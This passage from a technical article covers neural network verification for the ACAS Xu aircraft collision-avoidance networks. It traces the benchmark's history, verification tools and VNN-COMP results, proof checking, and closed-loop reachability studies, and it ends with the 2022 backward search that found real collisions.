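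Another group later found that rounding errors had produced false counterexamples to property 2 for two of the networks. False counterexamples are relatively easy to detect, since anyone can run the input through the network, but a false proof is more dangerous because it provides no input to check. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that this is a practical problem. They developed an efficient way to find inputs that contradict the robustness claims of a verifier that is complete in theory. As a remedy, Katz and colleagues suggested that Reluplex could produce proofs for a separate program to check, or repeat the critical steps in exact arithmetic.

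Even a correct proof about the exact mathematical network might not apply to the software on an aircraft, because the aircraft's computer also rounds. The result can depend on the number format and the order of the additions. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that the full-precision network is therefore the wrong thing to verify. For the ACAS Xu networks, rounding matters most where two advisories have almost the same score.

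### What the properties say about collisions

All ten are *open-loop properties*, which concern a single evaluation of a network. They do not describe how the aircraft move after an advisory or what the network will output a second later. None of them guarantees that the aircraft will avoid a collision.

Property 3 shows how large that gap is. The aircraft it covers are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at no less than 1,940 feet per second, so they will be within 500 feet of each other in less than 0.7 seconds. In that time, a turn at 3 degrees per second would move the ownship about 12 feet to the side. If the aircraft are at the same height, an NMAC is inevitable whatever the network outputs. The proof guarantees that the network will not output "clear of conflict" in this situation, but a useful advisory would have to come much earlier.

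Property 5 covers an even later stage of the encounter. The intruder is 250 to 400 feet away, already inside the horizontal limit for an NMAC, and tau is zero, so vertical separation has been lost. The proof that the network advises a strong right turn throughout this region is useful evidence of consistent behaviour, but it doesn't show that the system keeps aircraft apart.

The researchers also largely chose the properties themselves. They based their expectations partly on a plot of the best advisories in a head-on encounter, drawn from sample inputs. This is a sensible way to look for irregularities, but it tests a network against what its developers already expect to see. A safety case would need to derive the required properties from the ways an encounter can end in an NMAC. In their paper on robustness, Katz and colleagues call finding a specification a key challenge in verifying any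 network.

Katz and colleagues did not verify that following a network's advisories avoids collisions. They suggested doing this in future work by combining Reluplex with the safe regions that Jeannin and colleagues had developed for ACAS X. Those regions do not cover turns, so researchers would first have needed a comparable model of horizontal flight.

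## How the ACAS Xu networks became a standard test for verification tools

After Reluplex, anyone with a new verification tool could try it on the same problem. The 45 networks were public, and each had only about 13,000 parameters. Their five inputs were physical quantities, so a person could draw any counterexample as an encounter between aircraft. Researchers didn't have to explain why avoiding collisions mattered. The ten properties came with published answers and running times, ranging from seconds to days, that newcomers could compare with their own results. The training data stayed private, which *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* attributes to regulatory reasons, but tools could verify the networks without it.

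### Faster ways to answer the same questions

ReluVal (2018) replaced the simplex method with range calculations. It takes a box of inputs and computes the range of values that each unit, and finally each score, can have. If those ranges are too wide to show whether the property holds, it halves the box along one input and tries again on each half. Simple ranges quickly lose information about how values are related. For example, if *x* lies between 0 and 1, then *x* + 2 lies between 2 and 3 and *x* + 1 lies between 1 and 2. Ranges alone put their difference anywhere from 0 to 2, although it is always 1. ReluVal therefore carries formulas written in terms of the inputs through the network, and uses ranges only where a unit may be either active or inactive.

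Halving the input ranges works well for a network with few inputs. Cutting each of five inputs once makes 32 boxes, but an image has thousands of inputs, and cutting each of them would make far too many boxes to check. Neurify, from the same group, splits on hidden units instead and bounds the output of each undecided unit between two straight lines.

Marabou (2019), the successor to Reluplex, also repairs ReLUs before splitting on them, but it tightens bounds across whole layers and can divide a problem among many processors. Its developers checked properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks. Those 180 checks, plus one network for each of the other six properties, make up the 186 *instances* of today's benchmark.

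In 2020, Stanley Bak and colleagues introduced the first tool to handle properties 1 to 4 within ten minutes per instance, which became nnenum. It passes a whole set of inputs through the network, layer by layer. It stores the set as a *star*, a region bounded by linear inequalities together with a linear map that gives the current values of the units. A linear layer changes only the map. When a ReLU is active for part of the set and inactive for the rest, nnenum splits the set in two and processes both parts. To reduce computation, it first tries coarser sets that enclose the exact ones, and enumerates the splits exactly only where necessary.

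This is feasible because most combinations of active and inactive units never occur. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Xu, Vaughan and colleagues, 2021) shows a network with two inputs and 20 hidden units, which could in principle have about a million combinations, but only 91 appear in the square of inputs plotted. The 50 units in the first layer of an ACAS Xu network divide a five-dimensional space into at most 2.4 million regions, compared with 10¹⁵ conceivable combinations. Some properties were still slow to check in 2020; property 7 took 1.7 hours.

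The most successful approach since then combines *bound propagation* with *branch and bound*. The best-known example is α,β-CROWN, whose development team is based at the University of Illinois. The tool replaces each ReLU whose input could be negative or positive with two lines that bound its output from above and below, then combines these lines into linear bounds on the scores. If the input *z* lies between −1 and 1, for example, the upper line is (*z* + 1)/2 and the lower line is α*z*, for any α from 0 to 1.

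For the two-unit network that computes the absolute value of *x*, with *x* between −1 and 1, simple ranges allow an output of up to 2, and Reluplex had to split to rule out 1.5. The lines limit the output to at most (*x* + 1)/2 + (−*x* + 1)/2 = 1, which rules out 1.5 without a split. In harder cases, α,β-CROWN first adjusts the slopes α to tighten the bounds. It then splits on undecided units, discards the branches that the bounds settle, and continues with the rest, processing many at a time on a graphics processor.

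PyRAT, a tool from the French research institute CEA-List, also propagates enclosures, but on small networks it usually splits the inputs. Its times from 2026 show how far the field has moved since Reluplex:

| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | PyRAT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109.6 hours for 41 networks, timed out on 4 | About 73 seconds for all 45 |
| 5 | 5.4 hours | 3.2 seconds |
| 6 | 50.1 hours | 10.3 seconds |
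| 7 | Timed out | 1.8 seconds |
| 9 | 27.7 hours | 2.1 seconds |
| 10 | 5.5 hours | 1.6 seconds |

Some of the improvement is due to hardware, since PyRAT ran on a machine with 32 virtual processors and a graphics processor. PyRAT's times also exclude about 7.5 seconds of start-up per run.

The newer tools also filled a gap in Reluplex's results and corrected at least one error. Reluplex could not decide property 7, but α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 0.37 seconds, so the property is false. Reluplex had reported that 35 of 36 networks violated property 2. The 2026 results contain 34 violations and two proofs for the same 36 networks, so at least one of the violations Reluplex reported was wrong.

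### Results in VNN-COMP

The 2026 figures come from the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which has taken place every year since 2020. The organisers run all the tools on cloud computers of equal cost. Under the current rules, a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

The organizers of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition ran ACAS Xu as an unscored benchmark in 2022 (*The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, 2022). In 2023 they allowed 116 seconds per instance so that all 186 instances would fit into six hours (*The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, 2023). That limit still applies. In the 2024 competition, eight tools proved property 3 for one of the networks in 1.3 to 27.5 seconds (*The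 Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, 2024).

The two latest editions are those of Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Their ACAS Xu results, out of 186 instances, were:

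| Tool | Solved, 2025 | Wrong, 2025 | Solved, 2026 | Wrong, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 186 | 0 | 186 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 185 | 0 | 186 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 186 | 0 |
| CORA | 183 | 0 | 184 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 186 | 0 | 183 | 0 |
| nnenum | 186 | 0 | 183 | 1 |
| Bright | – | – | 179 | 0 |
| Act | – | – | 178 | 3 |
| NNV | 110 | 0 | 177 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 161 | 1 | 157 | 0 |
| n2v | – | – | 118 | 0 |
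| SuperSimple | – | – | 92 | 0 |
| Agate | – | – | 85 | 46 |

The property holds in 139 of the instances and fails in 47. Agate's wrong answers came from a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples. Act gave wrong answers on properties 5, 9 and 10, which several other tools proved. Vibecheck came second in the whole competition. Two people at Stony Brook University had an AI coding agent, Claude Code, write it over two months.

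The ACAS Xu benchmark no longer distinguishes between the leading tools. Three of them solved every instance in each of the last two years, and in 2026 PyRAT took at most about 25 seconds on any instance, out of the 116 allowed. The benchmark is still useful as a qualifying test, since ten of the 13 tools in 2026 missed at least two instances. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for a counterexample and then propagates bounds without splitting, solved only half.

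Researchers have started to make harder problems from the same networks. ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more undecided units. For example, a unit that always passes on an *x* between 0 and 1 can become max(0, *x* − 0.5) − max(0, 0.5 − *x*) + 0.5, which still equals *x* but contains two units that may be on or off. The 2026 competition included 120 ReluSplitter instances based on ACAS Xu and three image benchmarks, and Vibecheck and α,β-CROWN solved them all.

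Two other new sets use a format that can express properties of several networks, or of several runs of one network. Judging by its name, the "monotonic" set tests whether a score always moves in one direction as an input changes. All 50 of its instances had counterexamples, and four tools found one for every instance. Only α,β-CROWN solved all 50 instances in the "isomorphic" set, ahead of PyRAT with 40.

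### Rounding the inputs to a grid

*Input Quantization* proposes rounding every input to the nearest grid point of the score table before passing it to the network. The network can then receive only finitely many inputs, so a computer can try them all instead of having to prove properties over a continuous range.

For one combination of tau and previous advisory, the grid in the MIT experiment had 860,672 states, made up of 32 distances, 41 values for each of the two angles and four values for each of the two speeds. The original table was unavailable, so the researchers generated a similar one and trained two networks on it. The networks gave the table's advisory in 96.9 and 98.5 per cent of states. Evaluating every state took 0.38 seconds for the smaller network and 0.87 seconds for the larger. Property 9 covers only 60 of the states, and checking those took 0.002 seconds. ReluVal needed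 0.6 seconds for the smaller network and 171 seconds for the larger.

Another advantage of enumeration over analysing the network's equations is that engineers can run it on the aircraft's own software, so the result includes any rounding errors that software makes.

Rounding added only about 2 per cent to the running time, but it changed the controller, because the angles now move in steps of 9 degrees. This removes the smooth behaviour between grid points, which Julian and colleagues credited for part of their networks' good results. The number of states also multiplies with each new input, so the method suits ACAS Xu unusually well but would be useless for images. Bak and Tran later rounded states for a different purpose, to search backwards from collisions.

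### Repairing a network that fails

A counterexample shows that a network violates a property but not how to correct it. *Counterexample-guided repair* alternates between running a verifier and training the network further. Suppose an output must not exceed 1.5 and the verifier finds an input that produces 1.7. The training program adds a penalty for the excess of 0.2 and adjusts the weights until the excess disappears, while trying to keep other outputs close to their old values. The verifier then searches the new network. It may find another violation close to the first, and the process repeats until the verifier proves that the output never exceeds 1.5.

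*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* proves that this repair loop always ends for some simpler models and shows that it is not guaranteed to end in general, although the method often works in practice. Each round can change the network anywhere, so engineers have to recheck the other properties afterwards. These checks would have taken days with Reluplex and now take minutes.

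The ACAS Xu networks are a convenient test for repair methods because so many of them violate property 2. However, Katz and colleagues considered those violations acceptable. Forcing the networks to satisfy the property shows that a repair method works, but it could make the advice worse if the score table also violates the property. Nobody outside the project can check this without the table.

### What a good score leaves open

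The networks are tiny by current standards. VNN-COMP also includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. The usual defence is that aircraft computers need small networks, which is a good argument for this application. But success on the benchmark is weak evidence that a tool will work on other kinds of network, partly because the ACAS Xu networks are so small and partly because their five inputs make splitting and sampling unusually effective. The competition's two vision transformers have around 70,000 parameters each but 3,072 inputs, and α,β-CROWN solved only 123 of their 200 instances in 2026. Many control systems, like ACAS Xu, have only a few inputs, so the benchmark is a reasonable guide to those.

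The ten properties are sanity checks chosen by researchers, not requirements set by a regulator, and VNN-COMP applies three of them more widely than originally intended. Property 2 was meant for the 36 networks whose previous advisory was a turn, but VNN-COMP checks it on all 45. Properties 3 and 4 originally excluded three networks for which COC can be reasonable. VNN-COMP includes those three, and all of them violate both properties. These six cases and the 39 violations of property 2 account for 45 of the benchmark's 47 violations, so very few of the violations are evidence of bad advice. The benchmark still works for comparing tools, which requires only precise questions with definite answers, but the wider use of these properties matters when someone cites the benchmark as evidence that a collision avoidance system is safe.

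Ladner and colleagues describe the networks as "used to issue turn advisories to aircraft", a phrase that the competition reports have repeated for years. It suggests that aircraft use the networks in service, but none is known to do so, and DO-386 specifies tables. Certification authorities have to take this difference into account, although tool developers can ignore it.

### Wrong answers and proofs that others can check

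Competition scores also depend on how the organisers detect errors. They can run a claimed counterexample through the network, but they have no comparable check for a claimed proof. SobolBox, for example, samples a network's outputs, searches for their extremes and reports that a property holds if those extremes do not violate it. Its developer acknowledges that such an answer is not a proof. It nevertheless solved 84 per cent of the ACAS Xu instances in 2026 without a penalty because its guesses were right, although one had been wrong the year before.

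Rounding makes even counterexamples harder to judge. In 2025 the organisers found some that violated a property on one computer but not on another, so they scored the competition twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. The ACAS Xu results were the same both times. On an image benchmark, NNV had 190 accepted proofs and no errors under strict scoring, but 171 accepted proofs and 19 errors with the tolerance.

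The 2026 rules require a counterexample's inputs to lie exactly within the specified region. If its outputs violate the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets its points, but the organisers do not use it to penalize a tool that claims to have proved the property. The scoring therefore does not determine which of the two contradictory answers is mathematically right.

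A better remedy, which Katz and colleagues had already suggested for Reluplex, is for the verifier to write out its proof. Suppose that in one branch of the search it has derived *x* ≤ 1, *y* ≤ *x* and *y* ≥ 1.5. Adding the three inequalities gives 1.5 ≤ 1, which is impossible. The verifier records how many times to add each inequality, and a separate program, the checker, repeats the sum in exact arithmetic. If the verifier split the problem, it records a contradiction for every branch, and the checker also confirms that the branches cover all cases. Users then have to trust only the checker, which is much simpler than the verifier, even if the verifier is large, fast and full of rounding errors, or written largely by an AI.

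Developers of Marabou and NeuralSAT have published methods of this kind. VNN-COMP does not yet require proofs, but Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them as a longer-term goal. Even these proofs normally do not account for rounding on the aircraft's own computer.

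## Proving a whole encounter safe: VerticalCAS, HorizontalCAS and limited scenarios

Closed-loop safety means that the networks and the moving aircraft together never reach an NMAC. The ten properties checked with Reluplex do not imply it, because the system gives a new advisory every second, each advisory changes where the ownship goes, and the previous advisory determines which network runs next.

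Suppose two aircraft at the same height are 10,000 feet apart and fly straight at each other, each at 500 feet per second. Engineers have proved that none of the networks outputs COC for an intruder this close ahead. The network that runs after COC or a left turn advises a strong right turn, and the network that runs after a right turn advises a strong left turn. Every output satisfies the property, but the ownship turns 3 degrees right one second and 3 degrees back the next. It moves only about 13 feet sideways per second, so the aircraft are about 130 feet apart when they meet after 10 seconds. A steady right turn would have taken the ownship almost 1,300 feet to the side.

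Another property could forbid reversals, but a system sometimes has to reverse an advisory to prevent a collision, as at Überlingen. Whether a reversal is safe depends on how the aircraft move afterwards, so a proof has to include their motion.

### Conditions for a single output

Katz and colleagues suggested working out from the aircraft's motion which advisories are acceptable in each state, then checking the network against that list. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) applies this approach to VerticalCAS, a simplified open-source system for vertical advisories modelled on an early version of ACAS Xa.

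As in the 2016 analysis by Jeannin and colleagues, an advisory is *safeable* if strengthening or reversing it a second later can still prevent an NMAC. If a network gives a safeable advisory whenever one exists, some advisory will again be safeable a second later, and the same argument applies to every following second. An encounter that starts when a safeable advisory exists therefore never ends in an NMAC, even though each check covers only one output.

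Reluplex accepts only linear constraints, so the researchers replaced the curved edges of the safeable regions with straight lines that slightly enlarged the unsafe side. They then cut the regions into slices and ran 42,032 checks, which took 11 hours. Reluplex found counterexamples in 3,957 of the checks, or 9.4 per cent. In about two thirds of these, the network output COC, sometimes when a collision was imminent.

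Many of the other counterexamples arise more from the strictness of the condition than from flaws in the network. In some encounters, the region where a climb is safeable and the region where a descent is safeable touch at a single point. To satisfy the condition, the network would have to switch advisories at exactly that point, and an approximation can't be expected to do that. Julian and colleagues proposed checking only states in which at least two advisories are safeable. The condition also applies to states that no real encounter would reach, where a violation does no harm.

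### Forward reachability

*Forward reachability* starts from the beginning of an encounter and works out every state the aircraft could get into. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, applied it to VerticalCAS and to HorizontalCAS, a similar system that advises turns. The procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the range of possible states into small boxes, called cells.
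2. For each cell, use a network verifier to find every advisory that a network could give anywhere inside it.
3. Mark the cells in which an encounter can begin, such as those at the edge of sensor range.
4. For each marked cell and each advisory possible in it, calculate where the aircraft could be one second later, and mark every cell that overlaps this region for the next step.
5. Repeat step 4 until it marks an NMAC cell or the set of marked cells stops changing.

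If the set stops changing, further repetition would only produce the same set. If that set contains no NMAC cell, the proof covers all later times.

For example, a cell might cover states in which the intruder is 200 to 210 feet above the ownship and the ownship is descending at 10 to 12 feet per second. The only advisory possible in this cell is to descend faster, and the pilot responds by accelerating downward at 12 feet per second squared. After one second, the intruder is 216 to 228 feet above the ownship. If the cells are 10 feet high, this range overlaps the cells from 210 to 220 feet and from 220 to 230 feet, so the program marks both. The next step therefore starts from a range of 20 feet instead of 12.

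This enlargement is called *overapproximation*. It also occurs when a network gives one advisory in part of a cell and another in the rest, because the program assumes that either is possible everywhere in the cell. The marked cells include every state the modelled aircraft can reach, so a proof of safety is valid. But they also include states the aircraft cannot reach, so if the program marks an NMAC cell, the system may be unsafe or the cells may be too large. Smaller cells reduce the error, but halving the cell width in three dimensions makes eight times as many cells.

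Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, measured the effect on a standard control problem. A simulated car is too weak to drive straight up a hill and has to rock back and forth to gain momentum. They proved that a network always gets the car to the top if random disturbances are no larger than a quarter of full throttle. In simulations of the worst disturbances, the network still succeeded when the disturbances were almost half of full throttle.

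The same problem shows why step 2 needs a verifier. Testing 100 random points in each of the 341,523 cells missed one possible advisory in one cell. ReluVal found every possible advisory in 73 seconds, while Reluplex took about 16 hours.

### VerticalCAS

The VerticalCAS analysis assumes an intruder in level flight and covers the 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation and any length of time afterwards. It uses nine networks, one for each previous advisory. ReluVal took 5.5 CPU-hours to answer 52.5 million questions about which advisories the networks could give in each cell. In the earlier paper, Reluplex took 175 CPU-hours to answer 32.8 million questions about slightly smaller networks.

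The networks gave the same advisory as their score table 94.9 per cent of the time. The disagreements do not weaken the proof, because it is about the networks' own behaviour.

The pilot's acceleration matters more. In the strictest model, the pilot responds to an ordinary advisory with exactly 12.2 feet per second squared and to a strengthened one with 13.4. Under COC, the ownship may accelerate by up to 3 feet per second squared in either direction. Julian and Kochenderfer widened all these limits by the same tolerance until the proof failed:

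| Tolerance in feet per second squared | Smallest vertical separation when horizontal separation is lost | Proved safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 feet | Yes |
| 2 | 215 feet | Yes |
| 4 | 113 feet | Yes |
| 5 | 101 feet | Yes |
| 6 | 12 feet | No |

With a tolerance of 5, the proof covers every acceleration that the designers' Markov decision process (MDP) allowed during an advisory, but not all those it allowed under COC, which went up to 10.7 feet per second squared. A proof, unlike the MDP, has to exclude even the least likely path to an NMAC, so a table that is optimal for its model can be impossible to prove safe under the same model.

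Pilot delay caused a more revealing failure. When the researchers assumed that the pilot might be following any advisory from the previous three seconds, the program marked many NMAC cells. Suppose the intruder is slightly above the ownship and the system advises a descent. The pilot, still following an older advisory, climbs past the intruder's altitude, so the system advises a climb instead. By then the pilot has started the descent advised earlier, and the cycle can continue until the aircraft meet.

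Adding an online cost that prevents more than one reversal solved this problem, and the researchers could then prove the system safe with the delay. They modelled the cost by counting reversals and tracking the recent advisories that led to each cell. The proof therefore covers the networks together with this conventional rule. It assumes the strictest acceleration limits and a delay of at most 3 seconds, whereas ACAS X simulations usually assume 5 seconds for a first advisory.

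### HorizontalCAS

HorizontalCAS uses the same seven state variables as the ACAS Xu prototype, but fixes the ownship's speed at 200 feet per second (118 knots) and the intruder's at 185 feet per second. It has 40 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and eight values of tau. Each network has five hidden layers of 25 units, much smaller than an ACAS Xu network.

To make the proof easier, the researchers also changed how the networks received the intruder's position. Distance and direction are awkward to update after a turn and give loose bounds, so the researchers trained the networks on the intruder's distance ahead and distance to the side. Turning flight still needed far more computation than climbing and descending. The final grid had 74.1 million cells, and ReluVal took 227 CPU-hours to complete 14.8 billion queries.

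In the basic model, the intruder flies straight and the ownship turns at exactly 1.5 degrees per second for a weak turn and 3.5 for a strong one. Julian and Kochenderfer proved that once the aircraft are at the same height, they stay at least 1,046 feet apart. The set of marked cells stopped changing 115 seconds after the loss of vertical separation.

The proof tolerated very little change to these assumptions:

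- **Turn rates.** Even a slight tolerance in the turn rates of the two aircraft made the proof fail. The researchers lowered the alert cost, computed a new table and retrained the networks. The new networks alerted more often and were provably safe with a tolerance of 0.2 degrees per second. The MDP behind the table had allowed the intruder to turn at up to 1 degree per second.
- **Speeds.** The proof failed when both aircraft flew at the same speed, because overapproximation let the intruder come closer than it really could. If the intruder is faster and can turn, no avoidance system can give a guarantee, since the intruder could chase the ownship.
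- **Sensor error.** The proof also failed with position errors of up to 5 per cent of the distance to the intruder, and ReluVal needed about a hundred times as long. In many cells, the networks could then give both a strong left and a strong right turn, whatever the previous advisory. The analysis could not exclude an endless series of reversals, as in the example at the start of this section.

The researchers also tested how close an intruder could be when the system first responds to it. This matters when the ownship has to approach one aircraft to avoid another. They proved the system safe for all intruders that start outside a circle reaching 11,600 feet ahead of the ownship and 2,000 feet behind it. The proof failed for a smaller circle reaching 10,000 feet ahead.

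The method checks positions only once per second, a limitation that Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*. This makes no practical difference for HorizontalCAS, because the aircraft close at no more than 385 feet per second. If they are at least 1,046 feet apart at every check, they cannot come closer than about 850 feet between checks.

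### The ACAS Xu networks from limited starting positions

VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS are substitutes for systems that were not public, but two other groups analysed the released ACAS Xu networks. Both groups assumed constant speeds, an intruder that flies straight, perfect sensors and immediate turns. They also kept the two aircraft at the same height, so tau was always zero and only five of the 45 networks were active.

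Clavière and colleagues, at Collins Aerospace and two French research institutions, started each encounter with the intruder entering a circle of 8,000 feet around the ownship. They divided the possible positions and headings into 198,764 boxes and followed each box separately for up to 20 seconds. They simulated the motion with a method that encloses all possible positions between one advisory and the next, so the result does not depend on checks at separate moments. They used ReluVal to analyze the networks. If a box failed, they split it into eight smaller ones and tried again, up to twice.

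In 2021, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, in *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, chose ten encounters that would end in a collision if neither aircraft turned. In nine of them, the aircraft fly in roughly the same direction, because altitude rules normally separate opposing traffic. The tenth is head-on. They analysed each encounter with two tools, NNV and nnenum, and allowed for some uncertainty in the ownship's starting position. The table gives the figures from the later journal version, in which both tools used the same starting areas:

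| | Clavière and colleagues | Manzanas Lopez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting positions | Anywhere on a circle of 8,000 feet | Ten areas of 10,000 by 400 feet |
| Initial distance | 8,000 feet | About 44,000 to 120,000 feet |
| Initial headings | All that enter the circle | One per scenario |
| Ownship and intruder speeds | 700 and 600 feet per second | One pair per scenario |
| Time between advisories | 1 second | 2 seconds |
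| Proved safe | 90.3 per cent of starting states | All ten scenarios |
| Computing time | About 12 days in total | Per scenario, 172 seconds with nnenum or 39 hours with NNV |

The analysis proved safety for 90.3 per cent of starting states and reached no proof for the other 9.7 per cent. The first figure is not a probability of safety, and the unproved states do not necessarily lead to collisions. Coverage was lowest, at about 75 per cent, when the intruder approached from ahead on the left or right. Clavière and colleagues suggest that these are the most critical encounters, but they may just be the hardest to analyse. To save time, the program merged boxes whenever it had more than five to follow, which adds to the overapproximation.

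The starting distance also made a complete proof impossible. In an exactly head-on encounter, the aircraft close at 1,300 feet per second, and the model delays the first advisory by one second. Even if that advisory is a strong turn and the ownship keeps turning, the aircraft pass about 485 feet apart, which is an NMAC. No controller limited to these turns could prevent it. This happens only in a very narrow range of headings, so it explains little of the missing 9.7 per cent.

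Manzanas Lopez and colleagues present their complete success as an improvement on the 75 per cent, but the two studies tested different things. In their scenarios, the aircraft start at least five times as far apart, which leaves much more time to turn, and the speeds and headings of both aircraft are fixed. They say the scenarios are not meant to cover all encounters. Their system also updates half as often as ACAS Xu.

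NNV provides the stronger guarantee because it encloses the exact equations of motion. The faster tool, nnenum, replaces them with a linear approximation based on simulations, and the researchers judged its accuracy against further simulations. In two scenarios, the tools disagreed about which advisories were possible at one step. In simulations of one of these, the ownship's position differed by up to about 1,100 feet between the tools. Near a boundary between advisories, a tiny numerical difference can change the output and send the aircraft along another path. Both tools still found all ten scenarios safe.

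Researchers have also applied forward reachability to smaller networks. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that Irfan, Julian and colleagues used ReluVal to verify networks for ACAS sXu in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*.

*Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) proposed a series of problems to close the gap between such scenarios and the full range of encounters. The easiest vary only one or two quantities, such as the intruder's heading. The hardest varies the intruder's position and heading and both aircraft's speeds, and Sheikhi and Bak believed no tool could verify it at the time.

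They also ran a million random simulations of the hardest problem, with both aircraft at the same height and the intruder flying straight. About eight ended in an NMAC. When the intruder turned steadily instead, about 400 to 600 did, depending on the turn. The released networks are therefore not safe across their whole operating range, so better tools cannot prove that they are. Bak and Tran had already found such failures in 2022 by searching backwards from collisions.

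## The 2022 search that found collisions in the compressed system

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the 45 released networks always prevent an NMAC. Earlier closed-loop studies of these networks had fixed the speeds of both aircraft and kept them at the same height. Bak and Tran allowed every speed and heading in the networks' input range. The aircraft either stay at the same height, so tau is always zero, or approach each other vertically, so tau falls by one every second. They start each encounter more than 60,760 feet apart, just outside the distance at which the system becomes active.

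They otherwise made the task as easy as possible. The sensors are perfect, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. The ownship begins each turn at once, turns at exactly 1.5 or 3 degrees per second, and flies straight when the output is COC. A proof under these conditions would be only a first step towards showing that a real system is safe, but a failure would be more conclusive because nobody could blame it on a slow pilot or a noisy sensor.

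### Rounding the state and working backwards

The method extends input quantization, which rounds a network's inputs to a grid. Bak and Tran instead rounded the relative position, heading and speeds of the aircraft, from which the software calculates those inputs, and called this *state quantization*. They first used steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. For example, the software treats an intruder 1,230 feet to the east as 1,250 feet to the east, the middle of the cell from 1,000 to 1,500 feet. Every state in a cell then leads to the same advisory, which a computer can find by running the network once.

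The search uses *backward reachability*, which starts from the NMACs and works out how the aircraft could have got there:

1. Divide all NMAC states into parts. The intruder is always at the origin and flying east, which avoids checking the same geometry twice. There are 4 squares for the ownship's position, 11 ranges for its speed, 12 for the intruder's speed, 240 headings, 5 possible latest advisories and 2 kinds of vertical motion, which makes 1,267,200 parts.
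2. Take one part and move both aircraft back by one second, reversing the turn that the latest advisory produced.
3. Run the networks on every rounded state in the resulting set. Five networks could have been active, one for each possible earlier advisory. Keep only the states in which a network gives the advisory that the path requires.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for whatever remains. If nothing remains, no encounter leads to that part. If a remaining state lies beyond 60,760 feet, it is a legal starting point for an encounter that ends in an NMAC.
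5. Fly that encounter forwards without any rounding. If it still ends in an NMAC, the original networks have a real collision. If it doesn't, use smaller rounding steps and search again.

Suppose one part contains NMACs in which the ownship is heading due north after a strong right turn. A second earlier, its heading was 357 degrees. If only one of the five networks, the one used after a weak right turn, outputs a strong right turn at that point, the previous advisory must have been a weak right turn. The next step back therefore reverses a turn of 1.5 degrees.

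The forward method that proved HorizontalCAS safe counts some states as reachable when they are not. The 2022 search works backward, and its steps are exact for the rounded system because a second of flight at a known turn rate is a linear transformation that a computer can reverse. The search therefore produces complete flight paths that can be replayed.

Bak and Tran proved that repeated refinement always ends, either with a proof that the rounded system is safe or with a real collision. If all starting states in some small region receive the same advisories and end in an NMAC, their end states fill a small region of NMAC states. As the parts shrink, one eventually fits inside that region, and any path traced back from it is a real collision. A proof for the rounded system does not extend to the networks without rounding, so an aircraft relying on that proof would also have to round the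 state in flight.

### Four recorded collisions

The attempted proof failed almost immediately. On a server with 128 virtual processors, the search usually found a real collision in less than a minute, even with the coarsest rounding. Bak and Tran give second-by-second records of four collisions, two from the full search and two from searches over narrower ranges of speed. The last row below follows from the starting positions and speeds:

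| | Slow ownship | Tail chase | Fast ownship | Slower intruder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownship speed in feet per second | 140 (83 knots) | 114 (68 knots) | 964 (571 knots) | 111 (66 knots) |
| Intruder speed in feet per second | 1,113 (660 knots) | 1,100 (652 knots) | 1,198 (710 knots) | 390 (231 knots) |
| Tau at the start | 0 | 0 | 75 seconds | 0 |
| Distance at the first turn advisory | 59,661 feet | 54,540 feet | 53,264 feet | 35,436 feet |
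| Distance at the NMAC | 309 feet | 254 feet | 499 feet | 471 feet |
| Distance if neither aircraft had turned | 490 feet at the closest | 4,260 feet at the closest | 56,000 feet when tau reached zero | 75 feet at the closest |

In the first encounter, the intruder approaches from ahead on the left. The network advises a weak right turn at the first update within range, but the aircraft still meet 56 seconds later. Bak and Tran suggest a longer range, which would probably require retraining, or an additional output for advising the ownship not to turn. Even at the existing range, a strong right turn from the first advisory onwards would have kept the aircraft about 4,000 feet apart, but the networks advised a weak turn for most of the encounter. Flying straight would also have ended in an NMAC, with the aircraft only about 10 feet inside the threshold.

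The tail chase is more worrying. The intruder comes from behind at almost ten times the ownship's speed, and the ownship is already moving away from the intruder's track. The networks then turn the ownship almost 90 degrees, back into the intruder's path, which makes this an induced NMAC. Bak and Tran point out that a system can have a good risk ratio and still create such collisions.

The networks also caused the collision with the fast ownship. Without a turn, the aircraft would have passed about 4,700 feet apart horizontally, 36 seconds before losing vertical separation. Instead, a long weak right turn brought the ownship onto almost the same course as the intruder, so they were still close when they lost vertical separation. The final distance was 498.5 feet, just inside the limit. Bak and Tran think the ownship could have escaped if the networks had not continued the right turn in the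 last few seconds.

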